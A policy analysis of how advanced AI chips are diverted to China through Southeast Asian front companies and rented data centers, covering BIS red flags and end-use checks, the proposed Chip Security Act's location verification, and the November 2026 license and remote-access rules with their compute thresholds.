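Documents about particular buyers are more reliable but cover very few chips. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that investigates illicit networks, used Chinese procurement records to identify 56 restricted chips that universities and research institutes had bought. It also traced 50 shipments worth $13.4 million through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. C4ADS says this almost certainly understates the total. Company filings can reveal chips that would not appear in customs records. According to Chinese financing documents described by Grunewald, Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, rents banned servers in China from a drone distributor that had bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the filings.

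Photographs of servers can show that chips are in China, but a seller may reuse the same picture for many offers. AI models may also provide clues. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found traces of Blackwell chips in models from China. This suggests the developers used such chips, but they could have rented them legally in another country.

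### Nvidia's objections and the researchers' doubts

Nvidia maintained in 2025 that "there is no evidence of chip diversion", according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI outfits smuggling suitcases full of hard drives*. Grunewald and Fist answer that a lack of detailed evidence does not prove there is little smuggling. Chip companies have limited legal reason to find out where their products end up, and Chinese law restricts American investigations inside China. Guilty pleas since then have made Nvidia's statement indefensible, but they do not show that hundreds of thousands of chips have been diverted.

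Nvidia has a better argument about Megaspeed. After visiting more warehouses, Nvidia said it had identified "substantially" all of the chips missing from its first count. If so, those chips should be removed from Epoch AI's list, which would lower the rough estimate above from 610,000 to about 430,000 H100e. Grunewald points out that Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in those warehouses. Grunewald also notes that Nvidia told officials it had visited eight data center operators, two of which said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling.

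New allegations could also raise the estimates. Grunewald cites a report by The Information alleging that a former Megaspeed executive helped arrange shipments of about 240,000 banned chips, worth at least $7.5 billion, into China. The report relies on two people who know the executive. It is unclear how many of these chips the other estimates already include.

Grunewald and Fist think they may have underestimated how difficult smuggling is, because they modeled how it could succeed but not how it could fail. ChinaTalk questions how useful smuggled chips are in large clusters, since Nvidia would not service them. If Chinese engineers cannot repair the servers themselves, the chips provide less computing power than the same number of properly maintained chips would.

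## Why the real end user is hard to identify

Researchers have to estimate how many chips reach China because no one keeps a record of where each chip is and who uses it. An AI server changes hands several times before anyone switches it on. Each company usually knows its own customer and relies on that customer for information about later buyers and users. BIS can make sellers look beyond their direct customers and can inspect some sites, but most of the companies, records and machines are in other countries.

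### From the chipmaker to the tenant

Suppose Nvidia sells 800 H100s to a server maker, which builds them into 100 servers. A distributor in Singapore buys the servers and resells them to a company with a data center in Johor. That company rents them to a tenant, which trains AI models on them.

Nvidia knows the server maker well. It may also know the data center, since operators of large clusters often want help from Nvidia's engineers, but it could easily overlook an order for 100 servers. The server maker knows the distributor, the delivery address and the serial number of every machine, and it may learn more if a server is sent back for repair from an unexpected place. The distributor sees a purchase order and a payment.

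The data center operator sees the most, because it has physical access to the machines, signs the contract with the tenant, and knows where the payments and logins come from. But it usually can't see what the tenant computes, and few customers would rent from an operator that monitored their computing. The tenant knows who is using the chips, but if the user is a company in Shenzhen, the tenant also has the strongest reason to hide it.

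| Company | What it can see | What BIS expects it to ask | Why it may prefer not to ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker | The server maker's orders, some large projects | Whether anything about the order is suspicious | It is several sales away from the user |
| Server maker | Distributor, delivery address, serial numbers | Who the end user is and where its parent has its headquarters | A competitor may ask less and win the order |
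| Distributor | The next buyer and its payments | The same about its own buyer | It earns a margin only if the sale goes through |
| Data center | Machines, contracts, logins | Whether its tenants have a Chinese headquarters | Empty servers lose money every day |
| Tenant | The actual use | Who its own customers are, if it resells computing power | It may be the front |

Distributors can have legitimate reasons to keep their customers' names secret, since a manufacturer that learns them may start selling to those customers directly. A server maker that asks for the end user's name can therefore meet resistance from honest and dishonest distributors alike, and it can't easily tell them apart.

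### When a seller has to ask

BIS's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 732* sets out the seller's basic duty. A seller may rely on what the customer says without verifying it, unless there is a red flag, in which case the seller must inquire. The sale can proceed if the customer has a good explanation. Otherwise, the seller should drop the sale or submit the facts to BIS, for example in a license application.

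This gives sellers a reason to avoid asking questions, because an answer may oblige them to ask more, while a seller who learns nothing suspicious can ship. BIS tries to counter this by forbidding companies to "self-blind", for example by telling sales staff to discourage customers from discussing where the goods are going. What one employee knows can also count as the company's knowledge, so a worried email from a salesperson in Taipei can matter even if the compliance office in California never saw it. Still, the ban covers information that would reach the company in the normal course of business, so a seller that has never routinely asked about tenants is not obviously violating it.

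The general list of red flags from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had grown to 29 by the end of 2025, although BIS suspended the last one along with the Affiliates Rule. Five of them date from the bureau's October 2023 rule. BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits*, published on May 13, 2025, added 11 more that are specific to AI chips. The table shows the red flags most relevant to hidden buyers.

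| Red flag | Where it appears | What it may mean |
|---|---|---|
| The customer has little or no business background | General list | The company exists only to place the order |
| A freight forwarder is the final destination | General list | The goods are going somewhere the buyer will not name |
| The customer declines routine installation or maintenance | General list | A technician would find the servers missing |
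| Before October 7, 2022, the customer's website advertised an ability to make advanced chips | 2023 rule | The customer has hidden a business that the controls now restrict |
| The customer makes products for Chinese companies involved with supercomputers | 2023 rule | The goods will end up in a Chinese supercomputer |
| The customer never received these chips before October 2022 | May 2025 guidance | Someone set it up, or repurposed it, to get around the controls |
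| The customer will not say where its parent has its headquarters | May 2025 guidance | The sale needs a license under the headquarters test |
| The customer's address is close to that of a party on a US screening list | May 2025 guidance | The listed party is behind the order |
| The end user's address is a law office or virtual office | May 2025 guidance | The servers cannot be going there |
| The data center cannot confirm that it has enough power, cooling or space | May 2025 guidance | The servers will run somewhere else |
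| A cloud provider cannot confirm that its users have no Chinese headquarters | May 2025 guidance | A Chinese company will use the chips remotely |

Some of these warning signs are much more useful than others. The guidance flags customers that received no AI chips before October 2022, and also those that did but have bought many more since. These two flags cover nearly every company that has joined the AI boom, so they do little to separate honest buyers from dishonest ones, and compliance staff may learn to ignore both flags.

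The flag about power is much better because electricity is hard to fake. A standard Nvidia server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kilowatts, so 100 of them need

100 × 10.2 kW = 1,020 kW,

or about one megawatt before cooling. No rented office can supply that. A seller can ask for the data center's electricity contract, and a front company would then need either a forged contract or the help of a real data center.

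BIS also advises sellers to get a written statement from the data center confirming that the end user is allowed to operate there. It calls site visits or checks by independent auditors a best practice. Data centers of 10 megawatts or more deserve extra scrutiny because they could train large models for Chinese companies. Ten megawatts can power about 980 servers drawing 10.2 kilowatts each, which hold about 7,800 chips. A smuggler could stay below the threshold by splitting an order among several sites.

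The guidance recommends these steps but does not require them for every sale. The customer also supplies most of the information. A front company willing to lie about the end user will presumably sign a false certificate too. The certificate is still useful as evidence if the case goes to court.

### How an end-use check works

BIS can check on buyers in person. An official may visit the proposed buyer before BIS decides on a license application (a pre-license check), or visit after the goods ship to see whether they are where the exporter said they would be (a post-shipment verification). Export control officers, who are BIS employees posted at American embassies and consulates, do much of this work, with help from staff from Washington or other parts of the Commerce Department.

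To check the 100 servers in Johor, the officer would arrange a visit with the data center, usually with the Malaysian government's knowledge. The officer would ask to see the servers, compare their serial numbers with the sales records, and ask who uses them. If BIS cannot confirm that a company is genuine, it can add the company to the Unverified List, which makes exporting to that company more burdensome. Under an October 2022 policy, BIS can also start the process of adding a company to that list if the host government blocks a check for 60 days, and can start the process for the Entity List after another 60 days.

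BIS's first difficulty is deciding where to inspect. A license application names the buyer, but sales to independent companies in Malaysia needed no license until November 2026. BIS could still find some of these sales in US export filings, but those filings would not include a server shipped directly from a Taiwanese factory to Johor.

Officials who make an appointment also warn the company that they are coming. In the Super Micro case, the defendants allegedly had time to prepare replica servers before officials arrived. An unannounced visit would be harder to prepare for, but American officials have no right to enter a Malaysian building without permission.

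Sampling causes a less obvious problem. Suppose a data center should have 2,000 servers, 100 of them are gone, and the officer checks 20 at random. The chance that all 20 are in place is about

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36,

so the officer would miss the loss more than a third of the time. If half the servers were gone, the chance would be about one in a million. A short inspection is therefore quite good at catching a buyer who has forwarded everything, provided the machines are real, and poor at catching one who sells a few racks on the side.

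Even a perfect end-use check shows only the situation on the day it is done. The servers can be moved the next week, or they can stay in place while a Chinese company uses them over the internet. To rule out remote use, an officer needs the data center's contracts and access records more than the servers' serial numbers.

### BIS's budget and staff

BIS does this work with a small staff that also polices exports of aircraft parts, machine tools and much else. In 2024, it had roughly 150 criminal investigators and about a dozen export control officers abroad. One of those officers, based in Singapore, covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. BIS has typically completed somewhat over a thousand end-use checks a year worldwide, on goods of every kind. It does not routinely publish how many involve AI servers in Southeast Asia, so it is hard to judge how likely a buyer there is to get a visit.

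According to Miller & Chevalier, Congress gave BIS $44 million more for fiscal year 2026, and the agency started hiring, particularly agents and overseas officers. The increase brought its budget to about $235 million. For 2027, it has requested another $215 million, which would more than double the enforcement team and add specialized engineers. The company at the center of the Super Micro case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in two years, more than ten times BIS's annual budget.

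### Searching for the owners

A seller who wants to know who owns a new customer will probably start with a company register. Singapore and Malaysia let outsiders buy a company's basic record, which names its directors and registered shareholders. The record will show a Chinese parent that openly owns the company, but if a nominee holds the shares for someone else, it will list the nominee as the owner.

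Many countries have therefore created a second register for beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control a company. Singapore and Malaysia both require companies to identify these people, but make most of the information available only to their own authorities. An American server maker can't simply look it up, and BIS would normally have to ask the host government.

The United States has narrowed its ownership reporting rules. The Corporate Transparency Act, passed in January 2021, required most small companies to report their beneficial owners to the Treasury Department's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN). In March 2025, FinCEN exempted every company formed in the United States, so the requirement now covers only foreign companies that register to do business there. A new Texas or Florida company can again buy servers without telling the federal government who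 owns or controls it.

This matters because shells in the known cases were sometimes American. But the register would have been of limited use. Sellers never had access to it, so they could not have used it to check customers. Investigators in the Houston and Tampa cases seem to have had little trouble finding out who ran the companies. They needed to know who was paying, and a beneficial ownership report does not list a company's customers. The register would have helped most where an American nominee held a company for someone in China, assuming the nominee filled in the form truthfully.

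Sometimes the seller can identify the real end user from its own files. Miller & Chevalier describe one such case, which Cadence Design Systems, a maker of chip-design software, settled for $140 million. BIS said Cadence had reason to know that its customer, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a Chinese university on the Entity List. Cadence's legal team eventually spotted the connection and worked to end the relationship, but the company went on to supply another entity associated with both.

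#### What banks can see

Banks see who sends the money for a sale, which is harder to disguise than a shipping label. For example, EarthMade's payments from Malaysian shipping companies might puzzle a bank more than they would a manufacturer.

American banks must report suspicious transactions to FinCEN. In November 2023, FinCEN and BIS gave banks a standard phrase to include in reports about possible export control evasion anywhere in the world, so that investigators could search for those reports. Abdelhady's *BIS Guidance to Financial Institutions* quotes BIS as saying that banks' responsibilities under the EAR have "increased significantly" since Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The law firm MassPoint says that banks may not unreasonably rely on a customer's assurances, for example when they have reason to know that those assurances are false.

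A bank can't tell from a payment for "computer equipment" whether the equipment contains an H100 or an ordinary processor. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged in its October 2024 guidance that exporters generally know more than banks about whether the rules cover an item. And if a company in Shenzhen pays a company in Kuala Lumpur through Asian banks in a currency other than the dollar, there may be no American bank involved to file a report.

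### What Singapore, Malaysia and their neighbors can do

Unlike BIS, host governments can search a local warehouse, seize servers, and order a company to hand over its contracts. But they enforce their own laws, and buying an Nvidia server for a Chinese customer is not in itself a crime in most of Asia.

Singapore's main case shows how prosecutors can get around this. In February 2025, they charged three men with fraud, alleging that they had lied to suppliers about who would use servers or where the servers would go. Singapore's law minister said that the servers came from Dell and Super Micro, may have contained Nvidia chips, and had gone on to Malaysia. This $390 million case also appears in the estimates of diversion.

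The charge fits a front company that deceives its supplier. It fits less well when the supplier's staff know the truth, as prosecutors say some did in the American cases, because it is then harder to say who was deceived. It would not cover a buyer who openly ordered servers for a Chinese parent. Singapore's ministers said in 2025 that the country has no legal duty to enforce other countries' unilateral export controls, although they expect companies to take those controls into account.

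On July 14, 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry announced that anyone exporting, transshipping or moving high-performance American AI chips through the country would need a Strategic Trade Permit. The ministry relied on a provision of the Strategic Trade Act 2010 that covers goods not on Malaysia's control list. It requires a company that knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that someone will misuse the goods to notify the authorities at least 30 days before shipping them.

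The permit requirement is an improvement because it lets Malaysian customs stop a shipment for breaking Malaysian law. But it relies on smugglers to give notice, and one who labels a box of chips "electric components" won't do so. The permit also covers only chips that leave or pass through Malaysia. If a front company in Johor hands its servers to a Chinese-owned data center nearby, the permit doesn't apply because nothing crosses the border, even though the EAR treat the handover as a transfer that needs a license.

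When the United States imposed license requirements on the region in November 2026, the governments concerned mostly responded politely. In *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*, Ang (2026) reports that Singapore said it does not condone companies using their link with the country to get around other countries' laws. Singapore also said it was reviewing the details with American officials and asking companies about the effects. A Thai vice minister said that Thailand did not want to be "a hub for transshipment" and would look more closely at data centers. Indonesia said it was studying the effect on investment.

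Earlier in 2026, Indonesian officials raided the local subsidiary of Megaspeed as part of an inquiry the FBI had requested. They found unused server racks without GPUs, which suggests, as Ang notes, that no one ever installed the chips there, but does not show where the chips went. Malaysia's trade ministry said on November 13 that it was checking with customs whether chips brought into the country had left again and, if so, whether lawfully.

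These governments also want data centers, and a reputation for strict inspections could send investors elsewhere. But a reputation for smuggling now brings American license requirements, which may be worse for investment. The risk of those requirements probably gives these governments a stronger reason to cooperate than any appeal to the purposes of American export law.

### Asking the chip where it is

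If companies can't be trusted to say where a chip is, it might be possible to verify its location using the chip itself. The best-known proposal, ping-based location verification, relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light.

A trusted server at a known location, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result. The landmark checks the signature, which identifies the chip, and measures the time between sending the number and receiving the reply. Since the signal has to go there and back, the chip can be no farther away than

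distance = speed of light × round-trip time ÷ 2.

Take a landmark in Singapore that gets a reply after 5 milliseconds. Light travels about 300 kilometers per millisecond, so the chip is within

300 × 5 ÷ 2 = 750 kilometers.

Johor is inside that circle. Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometers from Singapore, is far outside it, and a chip there would need at least

2 × 2,600 ÷ 300 ≈ 17 milliseconds

to answer. In practice it would take longer, because light moves about a third more slowly in optical fiber and cables do not run in straight lines.

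A smuggler can delay a chip's reply but can't send it early, and a delay only makes the chip seem farther away than it is. A fast reply is therefore strong evidence that the chip is nearby, while a slow one proves little. If the chip in Johor sits behind a congested network and takes 40 milliseconds to reply, the circle grows to 6,000 kilometers and includes most of China. The operator would then have to try again or use a closer landmark.

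The method has two technical weaknesses. First, someone who extracts the secret key from a chip could put it in another device near the landmark, which would respond while the chip itself was in Shenzhen. How hard the key is to extract depends on the chip's design, and the price of smuggled servers gives people a good reason to try. Second, a missing response doesn't prove that a chip was smuggled. A smuggled chip may never respond, but neither will a chip that is broken, in storage, or in a data center cut off from the internet for security.

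A chip's failure to respond is still useful if BIS treats it as a reason to visit. BIS has very few officers in Southeast Asia, so a list of data centers where half the chips have stopped responding would help it decide where to send them. The test would also have exposed the replica servers, since an empty case with a copied serial number can't sign anything.

Location verification shows roughly where a chip is, but much of the difficulty is in identifying who controls or uses it. A 750-kilometer radius around Singapore includes all of peninsular Malaysia and much of Sumatra, so the test can't show whether a server has moved from an independent data center in Johor to a Chinese-owned one in Kuala Lumpur. It also can't show who is renting the chip. Location verification therefore works well against smuggling into China but poorly against front companies that keep the chips abroad.

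### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would require this kind of check. Representatives Bill Huizenga, a Republican, and Bill Foster, a Democrat, introduced it in May 2025, according to FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that supports the bill. Senator Tom Cotton leads the Senate version. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 0 in March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*).

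On December 8, 2026, a senior House Republican released the text of the annual defense bill, which includes new chip-tracking requirements for companies. The House could vote on the bill that week, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026). *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (The Business Times, 2026) reported that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee had approved including the Chip Security Act and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. As of December 9, it was not yet law.

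The version that Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered in June gives the most detail, though Congress may have changed it since. The Commerce Department would have one year to require a "chip security mechanism" on covered chips sent to or moved within a foreign country. The mechanism could be:

- periodic audits or inventories at the approved site
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all its chips are accounted for
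- ping-based location verification

Commerce could choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For instance, a Microsoft data center in Germany might only have to send a statement, while an unknown company in Johor would have to answer pings. This flexibility is sensible, but it could leave the law requiring little more than the paperwork that front companies already know how to produce.

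The same text lets Commerce keep a record of each chip's location and current end user, and require companies to supply the information. This may be the most important provision for finding hidden buyers, because it would combine the information held by the chipmaker, distributor and data center. However, Commerce would not have to keep this record, and it would still rely on those companies for the end user's name.

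*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman 2026) criticizes this and two other features of the committee's version. First, the bill calls for "periodic" audits, but only random or very short-notice audits would keep a company from moving things before the auditors arrive. Second, it gives Commerce a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. Rehman has no legal training, but the point about audits seems right, especially after the staged inspections in the Super Micro case. The June text is weaker than the committee's version in one respect. It says the final rule "may include" a requirement to report to BIS when a mechanism fails to confirm that a chip is where it should be, which the committee's version made mandatory.

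### The objections and the replies

The chip industry's main objection is that the technology isn't ready. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association, of which Nvidia is a member, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (Newsroom America, 2026) cites an MIT Technology Review interview in which Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, said Nvidia's reaction in technical discussions was "yeah, of course we can do this". Nvidia put nothing in writing and did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the account, so this rests on Foster's word. But Reuters had reported in December 2025, citing unnamed sources, that Nvidia had built optional software that could estimate a chip's location from network delays. The basic measurement is also simple,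 although no one has yet shown that it works for millions of chips, with few false alarms and against people trying to cheat.

In August 2025, Nvidia publicly argued that its chips should have no kill switches or back doors, because hackers and hostile governments could exploit them. Nvidia also has a commercial worry, since foreign customers may prefer chips that do not send data to anyone. A few days before Nvidia's statement, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain alleged security risks in the H20.

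This is a strong argument against a switch that lets someone disable a chip remotely, but a weaker one against a signed reply to a ping, because the ping's sender gains no control over the chip. Huizenga's text reflects this distinction by stating that nothing in it directs Commerce to require a kill switch, a mechanism that limits where a chip works, or location verification that needs physical changes to the hardware. However, a key protected only by existing hardware may be easier to steal than one in a chip designed for the purpose, and new software can contain mistakes, so the security objection does not disappear entirely.

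A government record that links every exported chip to its current user raises a separate privacy concern. It is much more intrusive than a location ping, which reveals roughly where a chip is but not what it is computing, and the locations of most large data centers are hardly secret. A European hospital or bank might reasonably object to appearing in an American database just because it rents a few servers. Under the June text, Commerce must allow for countries with data privacy laws and give priority to confidentiality when it later considers stronger mechanisms. The text does not specify who else in the government may see the record.

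The findings in Office of Rep. Bill Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025) also suggest that better tracking could allow looser controls and larger, faster shipments to partner countries. Accepting tracking in return would be worthwhile for an honest buyer in Malaysia, which now has to prove through paperwork that it isn't a front. But under the bill, Commerce would only recommend such changes, so a company that accepted tracking would have no guarantee of easier licenses.

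### Rewards and more inspectors

Many people have to know about a large diversion scheme, including those who repack the servers, remove the labels and book the payment. Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced a bill in April 2025 that would pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the fines that result from their information. The maximum civil penalty on a $50 million shipment is $100 million, so a warehouse worker who reported it could in principle receive $10 million to $30 million.

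Paying tipsters a percentage of the resulting fine would bring in information that checks on paper miss, including from people abroad whom BIS could never compel to talk. It would work best against companies with assets in the United States, because a shell in Kuala Lumpur can ignore a fine, and the tipster would then get nothing. BIS could solve this by paying rewards from a fund built up from other cases. It would also need investigators to sort through the tips, many of which would probably come from competitors and former employees with grudges.

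The case for more BIS staff is therefore hard to dispute, whichever other remedy Congress chooses. In the House Select Committee on China's August 2026 letter, Moolenaar called BIS enforcement officers "the most important obstacles" to Chinese efforts to exploit gaps in the controls. The Chip Security Act would add few of them. The Congressional Budget Office estimates in *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) that the act would create work for ten more BIS employees, at a total cost of $12 million through 2031.

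At CBO's average of $240,000 per employee, 100 more people would cost $24 million a year, which is less than the price of 100 AI servers in the EarthMade case. Officers posted abroad would cost more, and BIS would need time to train them. They would still need the host government's permission to enter a data center, so ten times as many officers could not carry out ten times as many useful inspections unless governments such as Malaysia's agreed to frequent visits at short notice.

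## November 2026: licenses for five more countries and for overseas data centers

On November 19, 2026, BIS began to require a license for advanced AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer seems to have no connection to China. It also began to require one for chips anywhere abroad that will give Chinese companies a large amount of computing power over the internet. A seller can now tell that an order from a front company in Johor, Malaysia, needs a license without knowing who is behind the company. But sellers and data centers now have to find out who rents the chips, which can be harder than finding out who buys them.

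The Bureau of Industry and Security introduced both requirements in an interim final rule, so they took effect before the public could comment. The Commerce Department cited the Export Control Reform Act as its authority to skip the usual notice (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule calls AI "super intelligence", or "SI", following an executive order.

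BIS released the text of the rule on November 16, four days after Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive. Huang had admitted an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom US officials suspect of being a Chinese spy. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) reports that the affair drew public attention to Chinese companies' use of data centers in Southeast Asia. The affair probably affected the timing of the rule more than the idea behind it, since a US agency had been studying the companies' rentals there since at least August.

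### Why a license by destination helps against hidden owners

If the Malaysian businessman in the earlier example orders 100 servers for the Hangzhou cloud company, the manufacturer needs a license under the headquarters test, but it may have no way of knowing who the servers are for. Under the new requirement, in § 742.6(a)(6)(iii)(A)(1), the manufacturer needs a license because the servers are going to Malaysia. The businessman can lie about his customer, but he has to give a real address to receive the servers.

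The manufacturer must now name the buyer and the intended use in an application, and several agencies can check these against intelligence and earlier applications before anything ships. BIS does not have to prove that the manufacturer knew about Hangzhou if it ships without a license. The agencies may still approve a front company, since they see the same Malaysian owner in the company register as the manufacturer does. But they can ask for more documents, and the businessman can't simply take the order to a seller that asks fewer questions.

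The requirement applies "to or within" the five countries, according to Morrison Foerster, so it also covers resales there. Shipments already on their way could qualify for a 30-day grace period. A 90-day delay applies only to data centers that were already serving Chinese customers, though some early news reports, including Garekar's, said it covered the whole rule.

#### The exception for American companies

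The seller does not need this license if the chips are for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States. It must report these shipments every month, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). A seller could therefore supply a Microsoft data center in Johor without a license but would need one to supply a Malaysian competitor there. Garekar calls this a "two-tier operating environment" that favors American cloud companies over local ones.

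The US government has a reason to treat American and foreign operators differently, because it can subpoena and fine an American parent company. Still, the difference gives American companies a considerable advantage. A Malaysian operator has to tell its customers that the servers will arrive if and when the US government approves them, and some customers will not wait.

The exception also makes the license depend on ownership again. Two of the companies in the recent prosecutions, Hao Global and Janford Realtor, were in Texas and Florida. A smuggler could set up a similar company, give it a subsidiary in Malaysia, and order servers as an American business. BIS would see the company's name in the monthly reports, and might notice an unknown Tampa firm among the mostly large cloud providers listed, but only after the servers had shipped.

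#### The choice of countries

BIS says the five countries present a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The evidence of that risk is strong for Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand, since prosecutors have described diversion routes through all three. Megaspeed had a subsidiary in Indonesia. Brazil's inclusion is harder to explain, because none of the best-known cases involved chips passing through it.

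Other countries with known cases, such as Japan and India, are not on the list. Prosecutors say the defendants in the Super Micro case had a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers for Megaspeed's financier, and C4ADS traced some smuggled chips through India. A front company in either country can still order servers without a license if the seller does not know who they are for. The rule lets the Secretary of Commerce add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser. This should help BIS respond when smugglers move to new countries, although it will usually learn of a new route only after someone has used it.

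Under the rule, governments that tolerate evasion could also face import restrictions, further license requirements and a lower status in the export control system. In May 2025, the same administration criticized the AI Diffusion Rule for offending dozens of countries by placing them in its second tier. The new list offends far fewer governments but is more pointed, because it names five countries as smuggling risks.

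Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said that most advanced chips recorded as sales to Singapore never enter the country (Tham, 2026, *S’pore can facilitate US checks on AI chip use*). According to the government's figures, Singapore accounted for 22 percent of Nvidia's revenue in 2025, but only 1 percent of the chips were used there. The new requirement depends on where the chips go, so a server paid for by a Singapore office but shipped from the factory to Germany should not need this license. There will therefore be far fewer Singapore applications than the revenue figure suggests.

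Wong was more concerned about chips that companies in Singapore actually use, and offered to help American officials check on them. Singapore had already helped BIS inspect goods and documents at Megaspeed in June 2025, the same month Nvidia stopped selling to the company. That cooperation is useful, but the inspection came after Megaspeed had bought billions of dollars' worth of chips, whereas BIS reviews a license application before the sale. On November 17, Singapore's digital development minister and BIS head Jeffrey Kessler agreed to work on practical arrangements for "trusted access" to American technology, which could make it easier for Singapore companies to get licenses.

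### Remote access before and after the rule

From 2009, BIS held that the EAR did not cover computing power supplied over a network. Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS took a similar view of software. An American company could let a foreign customer use a program on its server without this counting as an export, as long as the customer could not download the program and received no code, license key or controlled technology. Under those conditions, only the program's results went abroad.

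As a result, the Hangzhou company needed a license to put 800 H100s in its own data center in Johor but not to rent the same 800 chips from a Malaysian company, even though it could train the same AI model either way.

The House passed the Remote Access Security Act on January 12, 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs*, the bill would let BIS regulate foreign users' remote access to controlled items, and a perceived gap in the agency's authority helped it pass the House.

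Without waiting for that law, BIS added § 744.24, which regulates the chips that make remote access possible rather than declaring remote access an export. A seller needs a license to export or reexport chips, or to transfer them within a foreign country, if it has "knowledge" that they will go into a data center that gives companies from Macau or from D:5 countries, including China, more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power. BIS has long controlled other goods according to their use, including parts for supercomputers in China. Wiley concludes that the rule narrows the old position considerably but does not entirely reverse it.

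The rule calls the control a "logical extension" of the headquarters test, and it uses the same definition of a Chinese company. The control applies to data centers in Germany or Japan as well as in Southeast Asia. It covers 3A090 chips (including the weaker ones in 3A090.b), the computers that contain them, and related software and technology, but not separate high-bandwidth memory. Foreign manufacturers cannot rely on the *de minimis* rule, which normally exempts foreign products with a small share of American content.

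A data center in Virginia seems to be outside the control, because selling chips to it is not an export. A Chinese company could presumably still rent chips there without a license under § 744.24. This may be deliberate, since American officials can investigate a data center in Virginia far more easily than one in Johor. The Remote Access Security Act could cover rentals in both places.

BIS will review applications under § 744.24 case by case, which is more lenient than the presumption of denial it applies to sales to Chinese subsidiaries abroad. This may be because a provider that rents out servers can cut off a customer, whereas a company that owns its servers can keep using them whatever BIS decides.

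### How many chips 12,000,000 TPP allows

An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, so the threshold corresponds to

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 H100s.

The threshold falls between 757 and 758 H100s. At eight chips per server, the limit without a license is 94 servers. The 100 servers in the Johor example have a total TPP of 12,665,600, so renting all of them to the Hangzhou company would require a license.

Nvidia now sells its most powerful systems as racks of 72 chips that work together. The first of these, the GB200 NVL72, performs about 10,000 trillion operations per second on each chip at 4 bits, without sparsity. This gives a TPP of 40,000 per chip and

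72 × 40,000 = 2,880,000

per rack. Newer racks reach the threshold sooner.

| System | TPP of each | Number allowed |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,832 | 757 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 94 |
| GB200 NVL72 rack | 2.9 million | 4 |
| GB300 NVL72 rack | 4.3 million | 2 |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 rack | 10.1 or 14.4 million | 1 or none |

The last row has two figures because Nvidia advertises a higher 4-bit speed for running models than for training them. The higher speed depends on a form of compression. BIS does not count speed gained from sparsity, and it isn't obvious whether it would count speed gained from this compression. An operator with one such rack would need a license only if BIS counts the higher speed.

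A threshold fixed in TPP becomes stricter over time, because each new generation of chips reaches it with fewer machines. Software improvements make it less restrictive by letting developers do more with the same computing power.

The amount below the threshold is not trivial. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model, released in December 2024, took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, which have the same computing speed as H100s. On 757 chips, this would take

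2,788,000 ÷ 757 ≈ 3,683 hours,

or about five months. V3 is far behind the best models of late 2026, but a Chinese university or startup could do a lot of useful work without anyone needing a license.

The limit is much tighter for the largest Chinese companies. ChinaTalk estimated that Chinese users had remote access to about 1,026,000 H100 equivalents through 2025. Keeping all of that capacity below the threshold would require spreading it over about 1,355 separate data centers.

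TPP also measures speed, not total computing. On a plain reading, a customer who rents 2,000 H100s for a week crosses the threshold, while one who uses 757 all year does not, despite getting about 20 times as many chip-hours. A limit on total chip-hours would track the training of large models better, but operators would have to keep much more detailed records.

### Linked data centers and later changes of use

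An obvious way around the threshold is to split the chips among several sites. Suppose an operator rents the Hangzhou company 400 H100s in Johor and another 400 in Kuala Lumpur. Each site provides

400 × 15,832 = 6,332,800 TPP,

which is about half the threshold. But the rule adds up the computing power of "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describe these as facilities with a network that lets them share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. If the two sites work in this way, the total is 12,665,600 and the operator needs a license.

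The definition fits companies that train one large model across several sites, because the sites must then exchange data constantly. It fits less well if the Hangzhou company rents 400 chips from each of two unrelated operators and uses them for separate experiments or to answer users' questions with a finished model. Each operator may be unaware of the other. Morrison Foerster advises operators to consider separating the computers that serve Chinese customers from the rest, and singles out the threshold and the method of adding up sites as subjects for public comments.

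It is also unclear how to count several Chinese customers in one building. The preamble refers to computing power for "an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent, while Morrison Foerster writes of "companies". An operator with ten Chinese customers that rent 100 H100s each would be wise to add up their computing power until BIS clarifies this.

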